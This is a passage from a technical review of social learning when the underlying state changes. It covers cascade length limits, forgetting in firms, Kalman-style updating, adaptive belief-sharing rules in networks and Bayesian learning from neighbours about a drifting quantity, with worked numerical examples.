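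However, even the longest cascades are fairly short relative to the average time between changes. The maximum length K is never more than about 35% of that time, a limit it approaches when signals are very weak. At α = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, K is 19 periods, while the state changes every 100 periods on average. When a cascade of maximum length ends, the probability that the state differs from what it was at the start is only about α(1 − α), or 16% in this case. Most cascades in the model therefore end with the state the same as when they began, as in the 1992 example.

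### When change is too fast for cascades

A cascade starts only when people have enough matching evidence to push the public belief past α. If the state changes often enough, old evidence goes out of date as quickly as new evidence comes in, so no cascade forms.

The critical speed follows from the calculation of the longest cascade. Put the public belief exactly at α and add one more supporting action. The new evidence multiplies the distance from one half by 1 / (1 − 2α(1 − α)), and the fading then multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The belief ends up above α only if the product of these two factors exceeds one, which requires

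ε < α(1 − α).

If ε is at least α(1 − α) and at most one half, no run of good trials, however long, can raise the public belief above α. With α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.16. At ε = 0.2, the public belief never rises above about 0.755 however many farmers plant in succession, so the next farmer still follows her own trial.

Below the threshold, a long enough run of matching signals always starts a cascade. From any point outside a cascade, the probability of such a run stays above a fixed minimum, so a cascade is certain to start eventually. Starting one takes more agreement just below the threshold. Huang calculates that with α = 0.8, a cascade needs at most two supporting actions if ε is 0.01, but may need up to five if ε is 0.159.

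More accurate signals lower the threshold, from 0.24 at α = 0.6 to 0.09 at α = 0.9, even though they also give later people more information. When signals are 99% accurate and the public belief has reached 99%, one more signal can raise it only to 99.99%. A chance of about 1% per period that the state changes cancels that gain, so the next person still follows their own signal.

Since α(1 − α) is always below one quarter, no ordinary cascade can form when ε is one quarter or more, however accurate the signals are. But when the state switches almost every period, someone who is confident that the new crop was better last period can be confident that it is worse now. If ε exceeds 1 − α(1 − α), which is 0.84 for α = 0.8, people eventually fall into an *alternating cascade*, in which they alternate between planting and refusing the new crop and ignore their trials. This threshold is always above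 three quarters, so neither kind of cascade forms when ε is between one quarter and three quarters. Moscarini and colleagues include the alternating case for completeness and do not claim that it has much economic relevance.

Whether people can come to ignore their private signals therefore depends on how predictable the next state is. At ε = 0.5, the state is redrawn at random every period, so the past provides no evidence about it. When ε is near zero or one, today's state is a good guide to tomorrow's, and people can become sure enough of the next state to disregard their own signals.

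A group without cascades can still learn poorly. At α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, every farmer follows her own trial and is right 80% of the time, so nobody gains from watching the others. Each farmer's action reveals the result of her trial, but that information goes out of date too soon to change anyone's decision.

When one person experiments repeatedly, change in the state has two opposing effects on the value of experimenting. It makes new information more valuable now, because older information has become less reliable, but it also shortens the time for which the new information will be useful. People in the cascade model act only once and care only about that decision, so only the first effect matters to them. Change therefore works unambiguously against cascades in this model, but the result may not hold for people who make the same choice many times and can plan ahead.

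### Where cascades might still last

The proof that cascades end relies on the public belief drifting towards a point at which private signals matter. With two states and equal chances of switching in both directions, that point is one half and the condition always holds. Moscarini and colleagues extend the argument to more than two states, where beliefs during a cascade drift towards the long-run share of time that each state occupies. Cascades then end as long as someone whose beliefs matched these shares would still use their private signal.

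That proviso matters even with two states if one of them is much more common. Suppose that in each period the new crop goes from worse to better with probability 0.09 and from better to worse with probability 0.01. It is then better 90% of the time in the long run. During a cascade of planting, the public belief settles at 0.9, and a farmer with an 80% accurate trial never has a reason to use the result. The cascade is permanent although the state keeps changing. Moscarini and Ottaviani wrote in 1995 that any cascade stops if both switching probabilities are above zero, which is too strong when the probabilities are this uneven. The 1998 paper states the condition correctly.

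A safe option can have the same effect, as Moscarini and colleagues note in a brief remark about "insurance actions". Suppose a third crop always yields 85% as much as the right choice between the other two, and the wrong choice yields nothing. At even odds, a farmer's trial gives her only an 80% chance of choosing correctly, so she plants the third crop whatever the trial shows. Every farmer after her faces the same even odds and does the same. The drift of beliefs towards one half breaks cascades on the two risky crops, but it sustains a cascade on the safe crop, which is most attractive at even odds.

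This exception probably matters more in practice than alternating cascades do. People who are unsure which of two bold options is right can often find a compromise that works tolerably well in either case. They may then stay with it for as long as conditions last, and their choices would not reveal which bold option has become better.

The model also assumes that signals are bounded, and the formula for K depends on this. With unbounded signals, no cascade in the strict sense would start, although people might still act alike for long periods.

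The model also assumes that everyone knows ε. Suppose farmers believe ε is 0.01 when it is really 0.05, and otherwise reason as before. After two plantings, 18 farmers copy, as in the worked example. The last of them thinks she has about an 80% chance of being right, but her real chance is 56%. People who think the state cannot change at all never leave a cascade on their own. The guarantee that cascades end therefore applies only to people who expect change, and its value depends on how accurately they estimate the rate of change.

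### Remembering what was done but not why

Hirshleifer and Welch (2002), in *An Economic Approach to the Psychology of Change*, apply the same logic to a single person or firm that remembers its earlier actions but has forgotten why it took them. In an earlier working paper, *Institutional Memory, Inertia and Impulsiveness*, Welch and Hirshleifer give staff turnover as one cause of this forgetting. A new manager can look up what the firm did, but the people who knew the reasons have left.

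Hirshleifer and Welch compare this decision-maker with one who remembers everything. Forgetting makes the firm more likely to continue its old policy in a stable environment, which they call *inertia*, but can make it less likely to do so in a volatile one, which they call *impulsiveness*. Their stylised model has five periods, but the farming numbers show both effects in four.

Suppose a farm starts from even odds and runs one trial each season, with 80% accuracy. One version of the farm keeps its trial records. In the other, a new manager takes over each season and knows only what earlier managers planted. In all the cases below, both versions plant in each of the first three seasons.

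| Switching probability | Trials, in order | Farm with records | Farm without records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | good, good, bad, bad | stops planting | keeps planting |
| 0.01 | good, good, good, bad | keeps planting | keeps planting |
| 0.1 | good, good, bad, bad | stops planting | stops planting |
| 0.1 | good, good, good, bad | keeps planting | stops planting |

On the farm without records, the third manager plants regardless of the trial result, whether change is slow or fast, so the fourth manager cannot tell how that trial went. When change is slow and the fourth manager's own trial is bad, the first two plantings are still strong enough evidence to outweigh it. The fourth manager plants, even if the third trial was also bad and a record of it would have justified stopping. When change is fast, the first two plantings have lost too much of their value as evidence, so the fourth manager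 acts on the latest bad trial alone and stops, even if the third trial was good and a record of it would have justified planting.

Forgetting thus leads to too little change in a stable environment and too much in a volatile one, even though every manager makes the best use of the information that remains. The working paper finds that inertia in a stable environment is typical of a firm that followed its old policy for long enough before losing its memory. If the firm followed the policy only briefly, a new manager can learn little from its earlier decisions.

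Hirshleifer and Welch conclude that routines should matter more to organisations in stable environments than in volatile ones, and they offer memory loss as an explanation for some known psychological biases. Persistence with an old policy is weak evidence for that explanation, since habit or reluctance to admit a mistake could also produce it. Impulsiveness in volatile settings is stronger evidence, because neither would make people abandon a policy too readily. If memory loss is the cause, recording the evidence behind a decision along with the decision itself could reduce these biases.

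## Networks that follow fixed updating rules, 2008 to 2025

In the cascade models, each person acts once and reveals only which of two actions they chose. Engineers and computer scientists have mostly studied networks of *agents* (people or devices) that repeatedly report a full estimate. Each agent revises its estimate by a fixed rule that combines its neighbours' latest reports with new evidence. Every signal therefore changes some agent's report, so cascades don't arise. The difficult part is choosing how much weight to give new evidence, a problem that even a single observer faces.

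### One observer of a drifting number

Suppose a shopkeeper tracks the drifting demand for a product, using each week's sales as a noisy reading of it. The shopkeeper computes

new estimate = (1 − g) × old estimate + g × new reading,

where g is the gain. Write V for the average squared error of the old estimate, D for the variance of a weekly step and S for the variance of the error in a reading. Demand has moved since last week, so the old estimate now has an average squared error of V + D. The reading's error is independent of this, so the new estimate has an average squared error of

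(1 − g)²(V + D) + g²S.

The gain that makes this smallest is

g = (V + D) / (V + D + S),

and the error is then gS. In the long run, the error after one week's update equals the error after the next, so V = gS. Substituting this into the formula for g gives

V² + DV = DS.

With D = 1 and S = 2, the solution is V = 1, and the gain is 1/2. A shopkeeper who starts with no knowledge has an error variance of 2 after the first reading, then 1.2, 1.05 and 1.01, and it never falls below 1. If demand were fixed, the best gain would keep falling to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With drift it settles at 1/2, so each reading counts half as much as the one after it. This is the simplest case of the Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking moving quantities.

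The lasting error has two sources, and the gain trades one against the other.

| Gain | Error variance from drift | Error variance from noisy readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.26 | 0.11 | 4.37 |
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

In this example, setting the gain too low is worse than setting it too high. A shopkeeper who ignores the past entirely has an error variance of 2, while one who gives new readings a weight of only 0.1 has an error variance more than twice as large.

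### What neighbours add

Work on networks usually starts from a 1974 model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people repeatedly replace their estimate of a quantity with a weighted average of their neighbours' estimates. The quantity is fixed and no new evidence arrives, so the only question is whether people reach agreement and on what value.

In *Convergence of Rule-of-Thumb Learning Rules in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Nedic and Ozdaglar (2008) let the quantity change and gave everyone a new measurement each period. Its main result, according to *Social Learning in a Changing World* (Frongillo, Schoenebeck and Tamuz, 2011), is that estimates converge if the changes shrink over time. The quantity then gradually stops changing, so people can eventually learn the truth.

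Frongillo and colleagues kept the drift constant. In their basic model, everyone combines a new signal with neighbours' estimates from the previous period, using fixed weights. They proved that if everyone gives some weight to their own signals, the errors settle into a steady state that doesn't depend on the initial estimates.

They then let people choose their own weights each period to minimise their own expected squared error, given the latest estimates and a new signal. People must therefore know how everyone's errors are correlated, which is a strong assumption. When everyone sees everyone else, this process also settles into a steady state, and quickly.

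### Weights that suit each person but not the group

Every member can be worse off in that steady state than in one where they all use other weights. The table gives error variances when the drift and the signals both have variance 1 and everyone sees everyone.

| Rule | Two people | Very large group |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone with the best gain | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Each chooses the weights that are best for them | 0.586 | 0.555 |
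| All use the best common weights | 0.585 | 0.550 |
| Each also remembers one number | 0.577 | 0.500 |

In the large group, people who choose for themselves give their own new signal a weight of 0.555, while the best common weight is 0.591. Nobody has a reason to move to 0.591 alone, because doing so would raise their own error from 0.555 to 0.558. But if everybody moves, each estimate contains more new evidence, so the average of the estimates becomes a better guide in the next period and each person's error falls to 0.550. The arrangement is fragile, because anyone who went back to relying more on the others while the rest stayed at 0.591 could lower their own error to 0.546.

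People rely on the group slightly too much, so the herd externality appears again, even without a cascade. The loss is under 1% of the error variance in the large group and about 0.2% for two people. Reporting full estimates therefore removes most of the loss that occurs in the 1992 model, at least when everyone can see everyone else.

The larger loss comes from stale information that everybody shares. Someone who knew yesterday's state exactly would have an error variance of 0.5 today. Frongillo and colleagues proved that no fixed weights can reach 0.5, however large the group. Yesterday's estimates all contain the estimates of the day before, which contain still older ones, so neighbours have some errors in common. Averaging cancels their separate mistakes but can't remove these common errors. With the best common weights, the average of a million estimates still has an error variance of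 about 0.2 as an estimate of yesterday's state.

When everyone sees everyone else's reports, each person can recover the others' new signals by remembering a single number, a running estimate of the previous period's state. This estimate is the same for everyone, and everyone knows how much weight the others gave it, so each person can subtract its contribution from a report and find the new signal behind it. People then do as well as if they had seen every signal up to the previous period. In the large group, this lowers the error variance by about ten times as much as coordinating on better weights does.

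On sparser networks, the shared component differs from neighbour to neighbour and is harder to remove. *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) studies this problem with agents who choose their weights by full Bayesian inference.

### When the state grows as well as drifts

In *Online Learning of Dynamic Parameters in Social Networks*, Shahrampour, Rakhlin and Jadbabaie (2013) added a growth factor a. In each period the state is multiplied by a and then receives a random shock, so it grows without bound if a is above 1. The agents all know a, and each one averages its neighbours' estimates, corrects that average by a fraction of the gap between its own latest signal and its own old estimate, and multiplies the result by a.

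This rule can track the state with a bounded error only if

|a| < 2 / (1 − λ),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights that people give one another's estimates. For two people, λ is the weight each gives their own estimate minus the weight each gives the other's. If both weights are one half, λ is zero, and the pair can track a state that grows by anything less than 100% per period. If each gives 0.9 to the other's estimate, λ is −0.8, and the limit is about 11%.

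A person working alone has no such limit, because multiplying the latest signal by a keeps the error bounded. The second pair fails because each person corrects for the error in their own old estimate, although their new estimate comes mostly from the other person. The corrections overshoot, and the disagreement between the two changes sign and grows. Smaller corrections would prevent this, but the pair's shared estimate would then fall behind the state. Under this rule, relying heavily on others can make a fast-growing state impossible to track, however good the signals are.

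Below the limit, the error splits into a part from drift and a part from noisy signals, as it did for the shopkeeper. Only the noise part depends on the network. Neighbours help with drift only indirectly, by cancelling one another's noise so that people can safely use a higher gain. If people share their signals as well as their estimates, a very large group in which everyone sees everyone else can rely entirely on the latest signals and forecast as well as if it knew the current state exactly. In this version, Shahrampour and colleagues found that, under mild conditions, losing any link raises the average error. The most valuable new link tends to join two people who rely heavily on themselves and have few neighbours in common.

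In their comparison of networks, with a = 1 and both variances equal to 1, they report an error of 1.55 for a large network in which everyone sees everyone and 1.62 for a large star or ring, against an upper bound of 2 from earlier work. These are errors in forecasting the next period's state, which add one period of drift, so the 1.55 is the same result as the 0.550 in the table above. A person with no neighbours who uses the best gain also has an error of 1.62. In the star and ring that they analyse, the weight on each link shrinks to zero as the network grows, so the members are nearly isolated. The improvement from 2 to 1.62 therefore reflects a loose earlier bound and is no evidence that sparse networks help.

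### Why ordinary belief sharing reacts slowly

When the state is one of a few possibilities, agents usually report probabilities. In the standard algorithm, each agent first updates its belief on a new observation by Bayes' rule, as if the state were fixed. It then averages its neighbours' beliefs on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, Bayes' rule adds each observation's evidence to a running total. If the state is in fact fixed, the total grows without limit and every agent becomes certain of the truth, usually at an exponential rate.

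Learning a fixed state well causes the delay when the state switches. Suppose farmers publish the results of trials that are 80% accurate, one per season, and the new crop is better for 200 seasons. Results favoring the new crop then outnumber results against it by about 120, which puts the odds in its favor at about 4 to the power of 120. If the old crop then becomes better, results against the new crop outnumber results for it at the same rate, so it takes about another 200 seasons to cancel the surplus, as long as the old belief was true.

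Bordignon, Matta and Sayed (2020), in *Adaptive Social Learning*, illustrate this with ten agents who decide whether the weather will be sunny, cloudy or rainy. The evidence points to sun until period 200 and to rain from then on. The agent whose beliefs they plot shows no clear reaction until about period 350, when it switches to "cloudy", which is also wrong. It settles on "rainy" only at about period 550.

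The fault comes from assuming a fixed state, not from Bayesian reasoning itself. The standard algorithm puts no limit on confidence short of certainty, whereas a farmer who knew that ε was 0.01 would never start a season more than 99% sure, so four bad trials in a row would change her mind.

### The adaptive rule

Bordignon and colleagues changed the first step of the algorithm and kept the second. Their rule has one parameter, the *step size* δ, a number between 0 and 1. In each period:

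1. Each agent takes its old probability for each possible state and raises it to the power 1 − δ. It raises the likelihood of its new observation under that state to the power δ, multiplies the two, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.
2. Each agent sends these probabilities to its neighbours. It then takes a weighted geometric average of the ones it has received and its own, and rescales again.

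With two possible states, the first step amounts to

new log odds = (1 − δ) × old log odds + δ × new evidence.

This is the shopkeeper's rule with a gain of δ, applied to log odds instead of demand. Evidence no longer accumulates without limit. The log odds keep fluctuating around the average evidence in a single observation, even if the state never changes. *Adaptation in Online Social Learning* (Bordignon, Matta and Sayed, 2020), a short companion paper, describes this constant fluctuation as the feature that makes adaptation possible.

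The rule is designed to pick the right state, and the probabilities it reports are hard to take literally because they depend on a convention about how to weight new observations. A farmer with 80% accurate trials who used the rule would hover around odds of 2.3 to 1, or about 70%, even with a step size δ so small that she almost always favoured the right crop. In an equivalent version of the rule, agents discount the old belief but count the new observation in full. This version leads to the same choices, but its log odds are 1/δ times as large, so with δ = 0.1 the same farmer would hover around 4,000 to 1.

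### Speed against accuracy

After a switch, the influence of the old evidence shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ each period. The average log odds reach zero when half of that influence has gone, which takes

log 2 / −log(1 − δ) ≈ 0.69 / δ

periods. With δ = 0.1 this is about seven periods and with δ = 0.01 about 69, whether the old state lasted for 200 periods or 200,000.

This ability to adapt also means that agents go on making mistakes when the state is stable. Bordignon and colleagues proved that, for small step sizes δ, the probability of a mistake falls roughly as e^(−Φ/δ) as δ shrinks, where Φ is larger when observations are more informative. Halving the step size squares this factor but only doubles the reaction lag. The formula gives the exponential rate of decline, and the actual probability of a mistake can differ from e^(−Φ/δ) by a large factor.

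To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the world switches between two states every 100 periods. Ten people each get one reading per period and give everyone's beliefs equal weight. Each reading has a normally distributed error and, on its own, points to the right state 60% of the time.

| Step size (δ) | Periods until average log odds change sign | Mistakes once settled, one person | Mistakes once settled, ten people | Wrong choices per 100 periods, ten people |
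|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 8% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 22% | 0.8% | 4 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 13% | 0.02% | 7 |
| 0.05 | 14 | 6% | under 0.0001% | 13 |

Of these four step sizes, 0.2 is best for the ten people. The smallest does worst, as the memory of 25 signals did in the earlier example, because nearly all the wrong choices come just after a switch.

The group's main advantage is that it can react faster than one person with the same accuracy. One person would need a step size of 0.01 to be as accurate as ten people are with 0.1, and would then take 69 periods to react instead of seven. This follows from the paper's general result that if N equally well-informed agents have independent observations and equal influence, Φ is N times as large as it is for one agent. When agents' errors are correlated, the gain should be smaller.

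In one simulated setting, Bordignon and colleagues calculate that agents need about 2.7/δ periods after a switch to become dependable again, by a standard based on the error rate that is stricter than crossing even odds. They therefore recommend a step size δ that keeps this recovery time well below the usual interval between changes. They used δ = 0.1 in simulations where conditions lasted about 100 periods on average, and δ = 0.01 where they lasted about 1,000. In both cases, the adaptive agents made mistakes for a short time after each switch and then recovered, while agents using the standard algorithm lost track of the true state after the first switch and did not recover.

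The same simulations included a failure in which heavy noise made the observations useless. During the failure, the adaptive agents had an error rate of about one half at best, but they recovered when the data improved, before the noise had completely gone. Changes in the weights agents gave one another had little effect.

The rule does not estimate how fast the world is changing, so whoever sets the step size has to know or guess. It also discounts strong and weak beliefs by the same proportion. A Bayesian who knew ε would shrink weak log odds by a fraction of about 2ε per period, much as the rule does with δ = 2ε, but would shrink very strong ones by a much larger fraction. The analysis covers states that stay fixed for a while and then jump. Bordignon and colleagues expected the rule to handle smooth change too, but left that case for later work.

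### When the evidence changes its meaning

All these rules assume that agents know how their observations depend on the state of the world. A farmer, for example, must know how often a trial plot does well when the crop is good. That relationship can change too, for instance if a new pest attacks small plots more than large fields. An agent that keeps using the old relationship will draw wrong conclusions from new data, however quickly it discounts older data.

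*Doubly Adaptive Social Learning* (Carpentiero, Bordignon and colleagues, 2025) deals with both kinds of change at once. Each agent receives unlabelled observations and training examples labelled with the correct state. When a training example arrives, the agent makes a small correction of fixed size to its model of how observations relate to states, so old examples gradually lose their influence. It also updates its estimate of how often each state appears among the training examples and removes the effect of those frequencies from the evidence, so that a state doesn't seem more likely just because its label is common. The agent then uses the revised model to interpret its next observation, discounts its old belief, adds the new evidence and combines the result with its neighbours' beliefs.

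They tested this with photographs of cars, trucks and aeroplanes. Nine agents each saw one patch of a picture and had to agree on what it showed. The initial training set contained red trucks but no red cars. The correct answer changed at about periods 2,500 and 7,500, and red cars appeared at about period 5,000. Agents that learned their model in advance and did not update it followed both changes in the answer. But between periods 5,000 and 6,500, the agent whose results the paper plots often mistook red cars for trucks. With the doubly adaptive rule, the same agent adjusted within a few periods and then made no such mistakes.

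The success depends on the training examples, which also included red cars with the correct label, so the agents were still receiving the right answers. Without such feedback, an agent could not easily tell whether the state had changed or the meaning of the evidence had. In the farmers' case, full harvests could provide the feedback, but only after a delay.

The guarantee is also weaker than for the simpler rule. Carpentiero and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance of a mistake. One part of the bound shrinks exponentially after a change, while the other persists and is proportional to the step sizes. Halving all the step sizes therefore only halves the persistent part, whereas agents who know what their evidence means can expect errors to fall exponentially as the step sizes shrink. Actual error rates may be well below the bound.

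*Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments* (Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed, 2025) applies adaptive belief sharing to agents that must also choose actions. The agents estimate a hidden state together while learning by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Earlier methods ran many rounds of belief sharing before each step of learning how to act. Zhaikhan and colleagues show that one round is enough if the state changes slowly, because the beliefs from the previous round are then still nearly right. The agents can perform nearly as well as agents that see the state directly. The suggested applications are networks of sensors or maintenance machines.

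### Estimates passed along a chain

In the networks so far, most agents get their own fresh evidence. *On Word-of-Mouth and Private-Prior Sequential Social Learning* (Da Col, Rojas and Krishnamurthy, 2025) studies a chain in which only the first person observes the state. The second hears a garbled version of the first person's estimate, the third hears a garbled version of the second's, and so on. One motive is concern about AI models that train on the output of earlier models, but the paper also describes the chain as a firm in which junior staff report to a manager.

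They compare two arrangements. In one, everyone starts each period from their own previous estimate. In the other, which they call word of mouth, everyone starts from the last person's previous estimate. The table shows results for a chain of three, where the state drifts with variance 1 but is also pulled slightly towards zero, and each reading or message has noise variance 1.

| Average squared error | First person | Second person | Third person |
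|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of next period, own starting points | 1.55 | 2.27 | 3.34 |
| Forecast of next period, manager's starting point | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| Estimate after the latest report, own starting points | 0.66 | 1.58 | 2.73 |
| Estimate after the latest report, manager's starting point | 0.78 | 1.49 | 2.10 |

The manager gains by imposing the least accurate view in the firm on everyone else because the first person, who now has a worse starting point, increases the weight on the new reading from 0.61 to 0.74. The report sent up the chain therefore contains more news relative to the noise in transmission. For the second person, the effective noise variance in the news falls from 3.7 to 2.8, and the third person also benefits.

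Frongillo and colleagues found the same mechanism among equals. When people rely more on fresh evidence than is best for them individually, those who hear from them benefit. Here the benefit is much larger, because the people further along have no other source. Whether the firm as a whole gains depends on when it needs the estimates. The manager's starting point lowers the three people's average error once the latest reports are in, but raises the average error of forecasts made before they arrive.

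Da Col and colleagues proved that the word-of-mouth arrangement settles into a steady state for a chain of two people, and their simulations suggest that longer chains do the same. Neither arrangement can work well in a very long chain, because every link adds noise and only the first person adds evidence.

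## Bayesian neighbours estimating a drifting quantity, 2018 to 2023

When everyone sees everyone else, each person needs to remember only one number to remove the old information that all the reports share. But in most networks, people see only some of the others, and their neighbours have different neighbours. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023) asked in *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State* how well people can track a drifting state in such networks if each person chooses the weights that are best for them. They found that differences in the quality of people's private signals matter more than who sees whom.

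### The model

The state θ follows the rule

θ(t + 1) = ρθ(t) + noise,

where the noise is a normally distributed step with variance 1. If ρ = 1, the state is a random walk, like the shopkeeper's demand. If ρ = 0.9, the state also loses a tenth of its distance from its long-run average in each period.

A new person fills each position in the network every period. She sees her neighbours' estimates from the last period, or the last few periods, and gets a private signal about the current state. The signal's error has variance σ², which can differ between positions. She announces one estimate, which she wants to be as accurate as possible, and then leaves, so she has no reason to distort it to influence later estimates.

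Her neighbours' reports can tell her about yesterday's state at best. Dasaratha and colleagues define the *aggregation error*, E, as the average squared error of the best estimate of yesterday's state that she can make from those reports. Used as a forecast of today's state, that estimate has error variance ρ²E + 1. She combines it with her own signal by the shopkeeper's gain formula, so her final error variance is

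1 / (1/σ² + 1/(ρ²E + 1)).

This is lowest when E is zero. With σ² = 2, for example, it can't fall below 0.67.

### Why Bayesians end up taking weighted averages

The model lets people form their estimates in any way, but they use weighted averages because all the random quantities are normally distributed. Suppose the process has a first period, in which people have only their own signals and report them. In the second period, everything a newcomer sees is a sum of normally distributed quantities, and so is the state. The expected value of one such quantity given the others is always a weighted sum of the others, so her best estimate is a weighted sum of what she sees. Newcomers in the third period then face the same kind of problem.

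The weights depend on how large the errors in her sources are and how closely they move together. They don't depend on what anyone happens to report. If C is the matrix of the errors' variances and covariances, and **1** is a column of ones, the weights are C⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀC⁻¹**1**). For two sources with error variances a and b and covariance c, the weight on the first is

(b − c) / (a + b − 2c).

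Suppose the two sources have error variances a = 1 and b = 2, with error covariance c = 1.2. The weights are then 4/3 on the more accurate source and −1/3 on the other. Economists call a negative weight *anti-imitation*. The less accurate source is still useful because the two sources have much of their error in common, and subtracting a third of the less accurate estimate removes some of that shared error. The combined estimate's error variance is 0.93, compared with 1 for the better source alone.

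People's weights in one period determine how errors are correlated in the next, which determines the next newcomers' weights. In equilibrium, this pattern of correlation stays the same from period to period. Dasaratha and colleagues proved that an equilibrium with constant weights always exists and that it is unique for certain networks. Their numerical searches found no second one. People in equilibrium behave much as DeGroot assumed in 1974, but here the constant weights result from their own choices.

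### One source and many media outlets

An example from the paper shows why the problem is hard. On Monday, a source learns the exact state, s, and announces it. By Tuesday, the state has drifted to θ. Many media outlets each combine Monday's announcement with a private signal about Tuesday's state and publish an estimate. On Wednesday, a reader with no other information reads these estimates. If the state never changed, the outlets would repeat the announcement and the reader would know the state.

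An outlet whose signal has error variance 1 gives equal weight to the signal and the day-old announcement, s, because the state's daily step also has variance 1. Averaging the estimates of many such outlets removes their private errors and leaves 0.5θ + 0.5s, where θ is the current state. An average of 101 could mean that the state rose from 100 to 102, fell from 102 to 100, or stayed at 101. Reading more outlets doesn't distinguish these cases, because every estimate contains the same s.

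Now suppose that half the outlets have better signals, with error variance 1/3. They give their signals a weight of 0.75, so the two groups' averages are

A = 0.75θ + 0.25s

B = 0.5θ + 0.5s

and 2A − B = θ. If the state rose from 100 to 102, the averages are 101.5 and 101, and the reader calculates 2 × 101.5 − 101 = 102. The better-informed outlets have moved further from the old announcement, and the gap between the groups reveals how far the state has moved. The reader anti-imitates group B even though its outlets are doing their best.

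*Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, used a source that makes a noisy report about a fixed state. The arithmetic is the same, except that the reader removes the source's mistake instead of its outdated information. *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (2019) calls the fixed-state problem *information confounding* and shows that it can make learning arbitrarily slow. When the state drifts, each new step adds to the error that people share.

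### What happens in large networks

In a general network, everyone is both an outlet and a reader, and there may be no central source. Neighbours have an estimate of the past in common, and that estimate contains older estimates. If they give it different weights, an observer can separate it from the news, as the reader did.

Dasaratha and colleagues proved this for large random networks in which people belong to groups and the chance of a link between two people depends on their groups. Their condition, *signal diversity*, requires every group to have some chance of linking to a group that contains at least two levels of signal precision. Under this condition, as the number of people n grows, it becomes almost certain that the network has an equilibrium in which everyone's aggregation error is at most C/n, for some constant C. No behaviour could make the error shrink faster, because even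 someone who saw her neighbours' private signals directly would have an error of order 1/n. Worse equilibria may also exist, but the process leads to the one with small errors if it has a first period in which people know only their own signals.

If everyone's signals are equally precise and everyone sees only everyone's latest estimate, there is a single equilibrium, and its aggregation error stays above a fixed positive level however large the group is. Because the signals are equally precise, nothing distinguishes one neighbour from another, so people can only take a plain average of the estimates, which includes outdated information.

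People with different neighbours know different things, but a second theorem limits how far differences in network position can replace differences in precision. If everyone has equal precision, no network lets almost everyone's aggregation error shrink in proportion to one over the number of neighbours. The neighbours of a well-informed person become so alike that separating new information from old takes very large positive and negative weights, which magnify the neighbours' private errors. The theorem leaves open whether the error could vanish more slowly.

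The next table gives final error variances for a random walk (ρ = 1) when everyone in a very large group sees everyone else's latest estimate.

| Variance of signal error (σ²) | One person alone, with the best gain | Group with equal precision | Group with differing precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.70 | 2.10 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 9.51 | 6.94 | 0.99 |

The last column applies to a person with the stated σ² in a group where some others have a different σ². In the first row, differences in precision help the group as much as remembering one number did in Frongillo and colleagues' model. These differences also help in networks where nobody sees everyone.

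When signals are weaker, people rely more on one another, so their reports contain more old information. Dasaratha and colleagues show that when all signals are equally precise, the error can grow without limit as signals weaken and ρ approaches 1, but with signal diversity it never exceeds 1 in a large enough group.

The group may have to be very large, however. If half the people have σ² = 100 and the other half 200, someone must see more than 10,000 others to bring her aggregation error down to 0.1. The group also has to be larger when the two levels of precision are closer together. If the better outlets in the media example gave their signals a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.75, the reader would have to calculate 10A − 9B, and she would need 45 times as many outlets to keep the noise in her answer as low as before.

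Even when everyone's signals are equally precise, a planner could bring the aggregation error close to zero using information the group already has, as Dasaratha, Golub and Hak show in the *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State Online Appendix*. The planner would tell half the people to rely slightly more on their own signals than would otherwise be best, and the other half slightly less. The two halves' averages would then differ in the way that A and B do. Nobody would choose such a weight on their own, because the benefit goes to those who read the reports later.

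### How better signals can make a group worse

In the media example, suppose the less accurate outlets improve until they are as accurate as the others. The table shows the reader's error variance in estimating Tuesday's state, assuming she uses the best weights.

| Outlets' signals | 10 outlets | 20 outlets | 100 outlets | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All less accurate (σ² = 1) | 0.275 | 0.263 | 0.253 | 0.250 |
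| Half of each | 0.096 | 0.063 | 0.018 | 0 |
| All more accurate (σ² = 1/3) | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.064 | 0.063 |

With 10 outlets, the improvement helps the reader a little. With 100, it more than triples her error, because all the outlets now give the same weight to the old announcement and she can no longer remove its effect. The improved outlets still benefit, since their own error variance falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

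In other cases, making one person's signal worse helps everyone, including that person. Suppose everyone in a large group has σ² = 10 and an error variance of 2.10, and then one member's signal becomes useless. She can now only pass on what she infers from earlier reports, so her report shows everyone exactly what the others' estimates have in common. They subtract it and recover yesterday's state almost perfectly. Their error variance falls to about 0.91, and hers falls to about 1. If everyone started with σ² = 1 instead, the others would still gain, but her error variance would rise from 0.56 to about 1.

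The helpful person here has no useful signal and reveals only the old information. In fixed-state models, by contrast, a few people who see nobody else can help everyone, because their actions reveal only their private signals.

The theory gives an organisation that follows two independent quantities a reason to specialise. The organisation may track neither well if all its members are equally informed about both. If half of them have better signals about one quantity and half about the other, everyone can distinguish new information from old on both. Dasaratha and colleagues point out that this benefit is separate from the usual advantages of specialisation, such as gathering information more efficiently.

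Precise signals also give people more influence than in the standard fixed-state model, where influence is proportional to both signal precision and number of neighbours. In simulated networks of 40 people with five neighbours each, people with σ² = 0.5 had about 4.3 times the influence of people with σ² = 1, although their signals were only twice as precise. Influence remained roughly proportional to the number of neighbours. A more precise signal adds more new information to a person's report, whereas additional neighbours lead her to rely more on older information that others may already have. People whose signals were poor enough had negative influence, meaning that others moved in the opposite direction to those signals.

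### Calculations on village networks

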